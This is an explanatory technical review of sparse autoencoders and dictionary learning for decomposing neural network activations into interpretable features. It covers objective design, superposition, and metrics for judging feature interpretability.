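# Sparsity and regularisation objectives for decomposing neural network activations into interpretable features

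## What the objective has to decide

Interpretability researchers use sparse dictionary learning to write a trained neural network's activations as sums of a few learned directions. They hope that each direction stands for one thing a person can name, such as Korean text, an apostrophe or a staircase. An algorithm finds the directions by minimising a function called the objective. The data alone do not determine the directions, so the choice of objective can change which ones the algorithm finds.

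### Activations, neurons and superposition

A network reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and an image as a grid of small patches. At each layer, it represents every token or patch as a vector of numbers, called an activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) decomposes the activations of a small language model. Each activation has 512 coordinates, one for each neuron in the layer.

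Neurons are often polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in their own model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It would be convenient if each neuron tracked only one property of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes that ideal for an image classifier, with one neuron for the colour red and another for a left-facing curve.

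Superposition is the leading explanation. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d if small departures from a right angle are acceptable. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) takes this point from a classical result in geometry. The hypothesis is that networks use this room to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, giving each concept its own direction. Many of these directions then have some component along a single neuron's axis, so many concepts affect that neuron's activation. Concepts also interfere with each other, because a reading of one picks up a little of every other active concept whose direction is not quite perpendicular. These errors stay small if few concepts are active at once.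 *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data.

Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and still found polysemantic neurons. This can happen because a neuron that responds to several features can give a lower loss than one that responds to a single feature. Suppose a network has one on-off neuron and there are four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7.

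Researchers also haven't settled whether activations contain more concepts than dimensions. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) treats "few features" and "many features" as rival pictures and proposes experiments to choose between them. Most work on sparse dictionaries assumes the "many features" picture.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Stack n activations, each of d numbers, as the rows of a matrix X. Let D be the dictionary, a matrix with c rows, each of them a direction called an atom. Let Z hold the codes, one row per activation, where each coordinate (a latent) says how much of one atom that activation contains. The hypothesis then reads

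X ≈ ZD,

with c larger than d and most entries of Z equal to zero.

There are infinitely many invertible c × c matrices M, and each satisfies (ZM⁻¹)(MD) = ZD. The dictionary MD with codes ZM⁻¹ therefore reconstructs every activation exactly as well as D with Z.

Suppose two concepts lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dictionary has one atom along each, and each of two activations contains just one concept, at strength 1. Rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees changes the atoms to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 0) is now 0.71 times the first atom minus 0.71 times the second. The reconstruction is still exact, but each atom now mixes the two concepts. The code's L0, the number of non-zero latents, rises from one to two, and its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, rises from 1 to 1.41. The sum of squares stays at 1, so a penalty on squares could not distinguish the two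 dictionaries.

Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, give the general version. With an L1 penalty and atoms of bounded length, the only matrices M that turn every solution into another solution are those that reorder the atoms or flip their signs. Neither change affects how the dictionary is interpreted, and requiring nonnegative latents also rules out the sign flips. This eliminates one large family of equivalent answers, but it does not show that the remaining answer is the true one. Because the problem is not convex in Z and D together, there is also no general guarantee of reaching the minimum.

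When c exceeds d, each activation also has many possible codes, even with a fixed dictionary, because any d linearly independent atoms can be combined to produce it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the small networks that most researchers now use for this task, have the same problem. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) put the main designs in one framework and asked when the reconstruction error is zero. They used an approximation that holds when concepts are so rare that inputs with a single active concept dominate. If there are more latents than concepts, the resulting equations have many solutions, some of which recover none of the concepts that generated the data. Tang and colleagues showed such a solution on synthetic data with four known directions. Its error was close to zero, but its learned directions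 did not line up with the true ones. Their theorem covers the reconstruction error, with sparsity entering only through the encoder's activation function. It does not cover an explicit penalty on the codes, so it limits only what minimising reconstruction error can achieve, and a full objective may do better.

### The four parts of the objective

Nearly every method in this field minimises some version of

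‖X − ZD‖² + λ Σᵢ R(zᵢ) + Ω(D) + μ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ S(zᵢ, zⱼ)

over Z and D. Here zᵢ is the code of activation i, the weights wᵢⱼ are positive when positions i and j are neighbours and zero otherwise, and λ and μ set the strength of their terms. The reconstruction error, the cost R on each code and the condition Ω on the dictionary already appear together in Mairal and colleagues' formulation. The cost S, which links the codes of different positions, is the part that most SAEs leave out.

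The example above shows why the objective needs R. The direct choice for R is the number of non-zero latents, L0, but finding the best code under a limit on L0 is NP-hard for a general dictionary, so exact solutions are impractical beyond small cases. The L1 penalty is the usual convex substitute, but it causes shrinkage, a systematic underestimate of the latents that remain non-zero.

An L1 penalty also requires a constraint on the dictionary. Doubling the length of every atom and halving every latent leaves the product ZD unchanged but halves the penalty. Repeating this drives the penalty towards zero while the codes stay as dense as before. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hold every atom at unit length for this reason in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A penalty that only counts nonzero latents cannot be reduced this way, since halving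 a latent does not make it zero.

The case for S is less obvious. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, prove that shuffling the patches of an image together with their codes does not change the value of the usual objective. Without S, a latent that covers a whole staircase therefore receives the same penalty as one that covers the same number of scattered patches. Whether this does harm in practice is an empirical question.

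| Part | Choices, with methods that make them |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Squared distance to the activation itself (nearly all methods); squared distance to the output of a network component, predicted from its input (transcoders) |
| Cost or limit on each code | One active latent (K-means clustering); no negative latents (non-negative matrix factorisation, SAEs with a ReLU); L1 penalty (classical sparse coding, the SAEs of 2023); at most k active latents (TopK), or k on average over a batch (BatchTopK); a penalty on L0 (JumpReLU) |
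| Condition on the dictionary | Perpendicular atoms (principal component analysis); non-negative atoms (non-negative matrix factorisation); atoms of fixed or bounded length (L1 methods); a penalty on atoms that point in similar directions |
| Link between positions | None (standard SAEs); sum of absolute differences between neighbours (total variation); sum of squared differences (graph-regularised methods, including Mencattini and colleagues' Spatial-SAE) |

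Cunningham and colleagues directly tested the effect of the sparsity penalty on a real network. They gave Pythia-410M, a small open language model, sentences in which Alice hands something to Bob, and then replaced some of the feature activations with those from the same sentence about Vanessa. They counted how many features they had to replace before the model's predictions came close to those for the Vanessa sentence. Their sparse dictionaries needed fewer replacements than principal component analysis did, and a dictionary trained with the L1 weight at zero did not show this advantage. But a larger weight made the reconstructions poorer, and the closest match they could reach was worse.

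### The objective as a statement of probability

There is a second way to read the formula, which makes its assumptions easier to spot. Suppose an activation arises as x = zD plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate, and suppose that, before anyone looks at x, a code z has probability proportional to exp(−βR(z)). By Bayes' rule the probability of z given x is then proportional to

exp(−‖x − zD‖² / 2σ²) · exp(−βR(z)).

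Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by 2σ² gives ‖x − zD‖² + 2σ²β R(z). This is the objective for one activation with λ = 2σ²β, so noisier activations require a larger λ. Minimising the objective therefore finds the most probable code, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Squared error corresponds to Gaussian noise, and an L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails. If latents cannot be negative, only the right half of this prior remains.

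*Priors in Time* (2025) interprets the sparsity penalty as a prior to show what SAEs assume about language. A penalty summed over tokens corresponds to a prior that is a product over tokens, so it treats the codes of different tokens as independent.

The probabilistic interpretation has limits. Mairal and colleagues point out that least squares can be justified without Gaussian noise; the assumption is needed only for the probabilistic interpretation. The Laplace prior is also an odd description of sparse concepts, because a code drawn at random from it would contain no exact zeros. The zeros appear only because the MAP estimate is the peak of the posterior, and the L1 norm's corner at zero can put some coefficients of that peak at exactly zero. It seems safer to treat the prior as a way of making assumptions explicit than as a belief about concepts.

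### Solving for the code, or predicting it

The formula does not say how to find Z. Classical sparse coding alternates between two steps: with D fixed it runs an iterative optimisation for every code, and with the codes fixed it improves D. Each new activation needs a fresh optimisation. An SAE replaces that search with a trained encoder, which in Bricken and colleagues' version is

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + b′),

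where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and W, b and b′ are learned together with D. One pass gives the code.

The encoder's code can be worse than the best code available with the same dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues call this shortfall the amortisation gap. They prove that it cannot be zero for an encoder consisting of a linear map and a ReLU if the encoder has to handle every sparse combination of more concepts than dimensions, where two or more concepts can be active at once. In their example, there are three concepts, at most two of them active, in a two-dimensional activation space. Before the ReLU, the encoder's output is a linear function of two numbers, so it lies on a plane inside the three-dimensional space of codes, and setting negative values to zero cannot turn every point on that plane into the correct code. The theorem does not establish how large the gap is on real activations.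 One way to investigate this is to keep an SAE's dictionary, discard its encoder and optimise the codes directly, which they call inference-time optimisation.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms but chose the encoder, partly because of scale, as they trained on 8 billion activations. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot read. An encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU resembles the network's own layers, so it should be able to read similar features. This concern is reasonable, but O'Neill and colleagues report that more expressive encoders yielded more interpretable features on GPT-2 activations, which is some evidence against it.

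SAE training also produces dead latents, which never become active. Tang and colleagues give an example with two concepts and two latents, of which only the larger may be active. Suppose the first latent responds equally to both concepts and its atom points halfway between them, while the second stays silent. The total squared error is then 1. Giving each concept its own latent would reduce the error to 0, but every gradient is zero, so gradient descent leaves the SAE unchanged. Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by periodically resetting their encoder weights towards activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

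### From image patches to language models

The idea of learning the dictionary came from neuroscience. Mairal and colleagues recount that before 1996, signal processing relied mostly on fixed dictionaries such as wavelets. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary from small patches of natural images by minimising squared error plus a sparsity penalty. They obtained localised, oriented patterns much like the ones that cells in the early visual cortex respond to. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) addressed dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. Image restoration was a major application of dictionary learning in the following decade.

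Researchers applied SAEs to language models after the work on superposition. Hänni and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sharkey and colleagues trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on artificial activations built from known random directions. The SAE recovered the directions closely when the number of latents and the penalty weight were right. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues then published SAEs trained on real language models. Bricken and colleagues used between 512 and 131,072 latents for a single 512-neuron layer. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 by 2024.

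In a real network, researchers can't check the number of latents or the penalty weight against known feature directions, because there are none. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to use as test loss is used elsewhere in machine learning, but did not find one that satisfied them.

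## How the interpretability of a feature is measured

Researchers judge interpretability with several tests, each of which measures only part of what people mean by "interpretable". Many tests also give some objectives better scores for reasons that have little to do with interpretability.

### Explained variance and L0

Most papers report two numbers for an SAE. One is L0. The other is explained variance,

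R² = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation x, and x̄ is the average activation. An exact reconstruction gives 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs on language models, also report the loss recovered, (H* − H₀)/(H − H₀). Here H is the network's usual loss at predicting the next token, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace it.

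One can compute all three numbers without looking at what any latent responds to. In an extreme case described by Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE of unlimited width could assign a separate atom to every activation. It would have perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1, but its dictionary would be a list of the data. SAEs of ordinary width can also fit the data well without finding the right features. In the synthetic experiments of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. A good fit is still necessary, because a dictionary that reconstructs little of an activation leaves most of it unexplained.

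### Tests with known concepts

With synthetic data, researchers can compare the learned atoms to the directions that generated the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, build activations from N = 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. They compute the cosine similarity between every atom wⱼ and every true direction dᵢ, ignore its sign, and pair atoms with directions one-to-one so that the total similarity is as large as possible. The mean correlation coefficient is the average over these pairs,

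MCC = (1 / min(c, N)) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|,

where c is the number of atoms and all vectors have unit length. The one-to-one pairing prevents ten copies of one good atom from counting ten times. However, the SAEs that they recommend for this benchmark have only 4,096 latents, so even an MCC of 1 would leave three quarters of the concepts without an atom.

The MCC depends only on the dictionary. To test the codes, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the concept with the most similar direction and treat "the latent is above zero" as a prediction that the concept is present. Precision P is the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present, recall R is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires, and

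F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a dog latent fires on 80 of 100 inputs with dogs and on 20 inputs without them, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. If a poodle latent then fires in its place on 30 of those 80 dog inputs (feature absorption), the dog latent's recall drops to 0.5 and its F1 to 0.59, even if the dog atom still points in exactly the right direction.

Both scores can overrate methods that use L1 penalties. The cosine ignores length, and F1 depends only on whether a latent is above zero, so shrinkage that leaves a latent positive lowers neither score. Synthetic tests can also overrate methods with a fixed budget of active latents. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), the SAEs are allowed to use exactly as many latents as there are active concepts, which is unknown for a real network. One atom can also be close to several true directions when those directions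 resemble each other, so the paper compares methods only within the same correlation setting.

Synthetic activations are built as sums of fixed directions, but real activations may not have this structure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their synthetic benchmark as a minimum requirement, because a design that fails it is unlikely to work on a language model.

### Ratings and written explanations

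For a real network, the most direct test is to look at the inputs on which a latent fires and judge whether they have something in common. Bricken and colleagues worked out by hand what a few latents respond to, wrote a computable rule for each concept and compared the latent with the rule. For images, Mencattini and colleagues have a rater infer which object a latent represents and then score its activation maps from 1 to 10 on how completely, tightly and consistently they cover that object. Filled-in maps score higher on this rubric, so it may favour smoothness penalties, although maps that extend beyond the object lose points.

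Rating by hand is too slow for an SAE with millions of latents. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, hand the job to a language model. They record where each latent fires in a sample of 10 million tokens and show the model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked. The model writes a short explanation. A language model then uses this explanation to predict where the latent fires on other excerpts, and there are several ways to score the predictions:

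- Simulation: the model predicts the latent's value at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
- Detection: the model decides for each whole excerpt whether the latent fires anywhere in it.
- Fuzzing: the model sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places.

An explanation that names the right tokens but misses the context they need can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

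Suppose we are calculating a detection score for a latent whose explanation is "prices in dollars". The test uses 50 excerpts on which the latent fires, five from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 50 on which it does not fire. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) uses tests of this size.

| | Model predicts "fires" | Model predicts "does not fire" |
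|---|---|---|
| Latent fires (50) | 36 | 14 |
| Latent does not fire (50) | 5 | 45 |

The model is right on 36 + 45 = 81 of 100 excerpts, so the detection score is 0.81. Recall is 36/50 = 0.72, precision is 36/41 = 0.88, and F1 is 0.79.

Suppose the model recognised 24 of the 25 strongest firing excerpts and 12 of the 25 weakest. Counting only the 25 strongest, and still weighting firing and non-firing excerpts equally, would give the same latent and explanation a score of (0.96 + 0.90)/2 = 0.93.

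The equal split also makes precision look much better than it is. Paulo and colleagues say that a given latent activates on less than 0.01% of contexts. At 0.01%, a million excerpts would contain 100 on which the latent fires. The model would find 72 of them but also flag about 100,000 others, so an explanation can score 0.81 and still be far too broad.

The choice of excerpts matters for comparing objectives because the sparsity terms differ most in how they treat weak activations. Roughly, an L1 penalty lowers all of a code's latents, TopK sets all but the k largest to zero, and JumpReLU sets those below a threshold to zero. A rating based on the strongest examples misses most of this difference. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, explanations stayed more accurate at weak activations for transcoders than for SAEs. The choice of excerpts also affects the explanation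 itself. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from only the strongest examples were often concise but failed to cover the rest, while examples drawn evenly from all strengths sometimes led to explanations too vague to be useful.

The short excerpts introduce another bias. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to give poor explanations of latents that depend on longer contexts. An objective that links neighbouring tokens would therefore score lower if it produced latents that follow a topic over several paragraphs.

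Intruder detection measures interpretability without written explanations, by testing whether a judge can pick out the example that doesn't belong with the others. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, uses sets of four genuine examples and one intruder. Random guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time, and a latent counts as interpretable if the judge finds it at least 50% of the time. An earlier version of the study compared only latents that fire often, and almost none of those were clearly interpretable. If this holds elsewhere, the result of comparing two objectives depends on how often the sampled latents fire.

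Some latents are easier to understand by their effects than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the network produce words about reputation, although its inputs fit no simple description and its detection score is only 0.6. For such cases they propose intervention scoring. They activate the latent while the network generates text, then measure how much more probability a language model assigns to the explanation when given that text instead of ordinary output. Comparisons should hold the strength of the intervention fixed, because a strong enough intervention can force the same words every time, and that effect is trivial to explain.

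These scores assess latents one at a time, so a high average does not show that the explanations cover much of what the network does. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced each latent's value with the value predicted from its explanation, decoded the result and measured the network's loss. This measure gives more weight to latents that the network depends on more, and it penalises explanations that are too narrow as well as those that are too broad.

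### Similarity, labels and masks

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, score a vision latent by how similar its images are. A separate image encoder gives the cosine similarity sₙₘ of every pair of images. They rescale the latent's values to lie between 0 and 1, and weight each pair by the product rₙₘ of its two values. The Monosemanticity Score is then

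MS = Σ rₙₘ sₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ,

summed over pairs of different images. (The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but the text describes a weighted average, and the reported scores near 1 only make sense with the version above.)

Suppose a latent has values 1, 1 and 0.1 on three images and zero on all others. The first two images have similarity 0.9, and the third has similarity 0.1 to each of them. The score is (0.9 + 0.01 + 0.01)/1.2 = 0.77, while a plain average over the three pairs would be 0.37. The third image has little effect on the score because the latent is weak there.

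Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. For each of 1,000 pairs of latents, three people saw the 16 images that activated each latent most strongly and chose the set that looked more similar and focused. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement ranged from 56% for pairs with nearly equal scores to 94% for pairs with the largest differences. Because people saw only the strongest activations, the study does not validate the score for weaker ones.

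The score favours narrow latents. A latent that fires only on close-up pictures of koalas will score higher than one that fires only on animals, because its images look more alike. Scores therefore tend to rise as fewer latents are allowed to be active. Pach and colleagues found this pattern overall, but explained variance fell from 74.9% with 50 active latents to 31.3% with one.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that does not need a second image encoder. The similarity of two images is the number of latents active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. A latent's score is the average similarity among the images that activate it. This makes the score awkward for comparing objectives, because very sparse codes can score well without being interpretable. If every code has just one active latent, any two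 images that activate a given latent have identical sets of active latents, so the latent scores a perfect 1 whatever the images show.

Class purity is the share of a latent's firings that come from the labelled class that activates it most often. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) reports this measure and a version that weights each firing by its strength. For a TopK SAE with k = 32 on a supervised vision transformer, the averages were 0.24 unweighted and 0.42 weighted, so weaker firings came from the latent's most common class less often.

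The unweighted figure also depends heavily on k. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per class. With k = 32 and 8,192 latents, the average latent fires on about 195 images, so a latent firing at that rate cannot have a purity above 50/195 = 0.26. With k = 128, the maximum is 0.06. Purity is therefore a poor way to compare objectives that produce different L0s. The measure also undervalues latents for things like grass, which appear in images from many classes.

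If a dataset outlines the objects in each image, researchers can treat a latent's activation map as a predicted mask and compute F1 over patches. Suppose a staircase covers 40 patches and a latent fires on 10 of them and nowhere else. Precision is 1, recall is 0.25, and F1 is 0.4. If the latent also fired on the other 30 patches, F1 would rise to 1, so this test favours smoothness penalties, at least for large objects. F1 also depends on the threshold above which a latent counts as firing. *ConceptScope* (2025) avoids choosing a threshold by measuring the area under the precision-recall curve as the threshold varies, so scaling all of a latent's activations down by the same factor doesn't change its score. Its maps have only 16 × 16 patches, and scores are lower for small objects.

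### Probing, removal and steering

Another approach is to test how useful the latents are for a task. In k-sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues take a labelled concept such as sentiment and select the k latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples. They then train a linear classifier on those latents alone. With k = 1, high accuracy means that one latent carries most of the concept. An objective that divides sentiment into ten precise latents will score poorly at k = 1, even if each latent is easy to understand.

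Other tests in the suite change the values of latents. Targeted probe perturbation sets the main latents for one class to zero and checks that a classifier for that class gets worse while classifiers for other classes do not. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on gender when predicting profession, and checks whether zeroing a few gender latents removes that reliance. RAVEL, a test from earlier work, transfers some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the network then gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there. All of these tests favour objectives that give each labelled concept its own small set of latents. The suite also measures the absorption rate.

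Researchers can test a latent by steering, which means setting it to a chosen value and observing the model's output. Pach and colleagues steered a pencil latent in the vision encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and asked for a love poem. As they raised the latent's value, the poem became one about pencils. They also steered 1,000 latents in turn, each time asking the model to describe a blank white image in one word. Steering raised the average similarity between that word and the images that activate the latent most strongly from 0.21 to 0.26. For comparison, the similarity was 0.19 for random pairs of images and class names and 0.28 for correct pairs.

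In a steering test, the experimenter sets the latent's strength, so shrinkage and errors in when the latent fires don't affect the result. Success is therefore mainly evidence about the atom. Karvonen and colleagues point out that steering a few latents can work even when many others represent the same concept. Zeroing latents is a stricter test, because it removes the concept only if the experimenter has found every latent that represents it.

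### Words with several meanings

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, test whether latents separate the meanings of a word. They use 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with "space" for astronauts and the "space" between someone's teeth. For each pair, they check whether the same latent activates most strongly at that word in both sentences. It should if the meanings match, but not if they differ.

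Treating "same latent" as a prediction of "same meaning" gives precision, recall and F1. On GPT-2 Small, SAEs with an ordinary ReLU and an L1 penalty had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. One might expect the reverse, since researchers developed JumpReLU and TopK to get a better fit at a given sparsity.

This ranking is weak evidence, partly because the TopK SAEs had k between 96 and 384 for activations with only 768 dimensions, which is mostly far above the usual values. F1 can also be high for latents that don't depend on meaning. If the strongest latent just identifies the word "space", it is the same in every pair, so recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Accuracy is a better guide, since that SAE would get 0.5, the same as guessing. Specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different strongest latents, has the opposite problem. Minegishi and colleagues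 found that an SAE with random activations reaches the maximum. They also acknowledge that the strongest latent may be unrelated to the word's meaning. Weaker latents don't affect the result, even if they separate the meanings.

### Comparison with a dictionary built from labels

It is hard to know what counts as a good score on these tests without something to compare it to. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) builds a reference dictionary for a task that researchers already understand fairly well. In this task, GPT-2 Small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the indirect object (Mary), the repeated subject (John) and which name comes first.

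The labelled dictionary has one atom for each value of each attribute. The atom for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. Adding the overall average and the three relevant atoms reconstructs an activation. To change Mary to Anna, one subtracts Mary's atom and adds Anna's. In more than 80% of cases, edits like this led to the same prediction as swapping in the activation from a real sentence with the new value. This is weak evidence for the subject's name, because leaving the activation unedited often gave the same prediction too. A good sparse dictionary for the task therefore exists, but SAEs may not find a comparable one.

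Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty, some on sentences from the task and some on general web text, and ran three tests:

- Reconstruction: does the network still do the task when it receives only the reconstructions, and does it fail when the reconstructions are removed? The task-trained SAEs did clearly worse than the labelled dictionary, and the web-trained ones worse still.
- Control: how many latents must change to edit one attribute? A greedy search chose the latents separately for each sentence, without using any interpretation. With up to six changes, the task-trained SAEs could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. The web-trained SAEs often needed 32 or more.
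- Interpretation: does a latent's firing match an attribute, or a simple combination of attribute values, with a high F1? Many latents in both kinds of SAE did. In the task-trained SAEs, keeping only the latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the network's performance.

Task-trained SAEs whose atoms stayed at their random starting values did much worse on the control test than ordinary task-trained SAEs, but about as well as the web-trained ones. The web-trained SAEs had many latents with good interpretations but were no better for control than SAEs with random atoms, which is a good reason not to rely on interpretation scores alone.

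Feature occlusion, as Makelov and colleagues call it, is one of two failures that seem related to the objective. In one part of the network, the subject's name and the indirect object's name both affect the prediction, but the indirect object's atoms are slightly longer. Over a wide range of dictionary sizes and L1 weights, the SAEs learned latents for many indirect objects but few subjects. When the researchers subtracted part of the indirect-object component from the activations, more subject latents appeared, which suggests that the difference in length was at least partly responsible.

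The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values, across ten or more latents with no clear meaning. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, Makelov and colleagues found that an SAE with enough suitably randomised latents gets a lower total loss than one with a single latent per cluster. This holds for any L1 weight and with unlimited data, so better optimisation would not remove the problem.

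The comparison favours objectives whose latents match the labels that people chose, although another set of attributes might describe the network equally well. The control test reduces this bias because it doesn't require a latent to match any label, but it still penalises splitting. The study covers one task and one small network, without exhaustive tuning. It tests only L1-trained SAEs, so it does not show whether other sparsity terms would avoid these failures.

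## Squared error and other measures of fit

Nearly every objective in this field measures fit by squared error. On its own, squared error favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, but these may not be the directions that represent concepts or matter to the network's computation.

### Principal component analysis

With no penalty on the codes and only c atoms, fewer than the d dimensions of the activations, the objective is to minimise ‖X − ZD‖² over Z and D. The Eckart–Young theorem gives the solution in terms of the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular unit directions and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … . The first c columns of V form an optimal dictionary, and the remaining error is the sum of the squared singular values left out. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average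 activation from every row of X, so σⱼ²/n is then the variance along direction j. Hänni and colleagues point out that allowing one more atom does not change the ones already found.

Suppose two concepts lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each activation contains exactly one of them, equally often. The average activation is (½, ½). Subtracting it leaves (½, −½) and (−½, ½), which lie on one line, so a single component, (1, −1)/√2, reconstructs both exactly. The error is zero, but the component represents the difference between the two concepts rather than either one. Without the subtraction, any one direction leaves the same average squared error, ½, so minimising the error doesn't favour the concept directions over any others.

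PCA also misses concepts that do not vary. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, give the example of a dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog. The head becomes part of the average, so no component needs to represent it. On activations from the image classifier ResNet-50, PCA had a relative error of 0.54, against 0.57 for non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and 0.66 for K-means. But its directions changed the most from one subset of the images to another, with an instability score of 0.38, against 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for K-means. Some instability is expected, because a small change in the data can rotate two components whose variances are nearly equal.

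### Rare, faint and irrelevant directions

If a concept has strength s, occurs in a fraction p of activations and lies at right angles to everything else, leaving it out adds ps² to the average squared error. For a concept of strength 1 that occurs in 10% of activations, the increase is 0.1. It is 0.001 for an equally strong concept that occurs in 0.1% of activations, and also for one of strength 0.1 that occurs in 10%. A dictionary with too few atoms for all three will tend to drop the last two, even if the network's output depends on them. This is consistent with the occlusion that Makelov and colleagues found, where the slightly longer atoms for the indirect object crowded out those for the subject.

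The opposite also happens. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that the first principal component of the activations before layer 10 of GPT-2 Small mostly separates the first token of a text, where activations are enormous, from the rest. At all other positions, they replaced the activation's component along this direction with one from another text. This changed the network's predictions by a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero if they are identical) of only 0.01, the smallest change for any of the first 30 components. Yet an SAE trained on squared error had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the output had two features in the same region.

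The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its effect. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random perturbations to activations and found only a weak correlation between a perturbation's length and the change in the network's loss. The effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the perturbation's direction.

Squared error also compares activations, not the concepts behind them, as *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) emphasises. Suppose two concepts have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and an SAE mistakes one for the other. The squared distance between the correct code (1, 0) and the mistaken code (0, 1) is 2, but the squared error in the activation is only 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. The paper proposes reweighting the error to narrow this gap, which disappears when concepts are extremely sparse. Sometimes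 a lower error even requires atoms that mix concepts, as proved in the later discussion of sparse and accurate dictionaries.

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, studied which information survives in a reconstruction. One fits a regularised linear readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, then compares their predictions. Deshpande proves that two reconstructions with equal squared error and equal L0 can preserve different readouts. If the only constraint is the number of directions, and all possible targets count equally, dropping a direction costs

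(σ² / (σ² + r))²,

where r grows with the strength of the regularisation. With r = 1, directions with σ² = 100 and σ² = 4 cost 0.98 and 0.64, while their squared-error costs are 100 and 4. Weak directions matter much more on this measure, but the order is the same, so PCA's directions are still optimal. The order can change if some targets receive more weight than others.

Deshpande then added the disagreement between readouts to the loss of SAEs on GPT-2 Small. In three pairs of runs, this reduced the disagreement on held-out text by 10.6–11.4% without increasing the squared error. But the new SAEs did worse on the task of naming the indirect object, and in one pair of SAEs on a Pythia model, probes restricted to a few latents did not improve. A reconstruction can evidently keep more information about a concept without having a separate latent for it.

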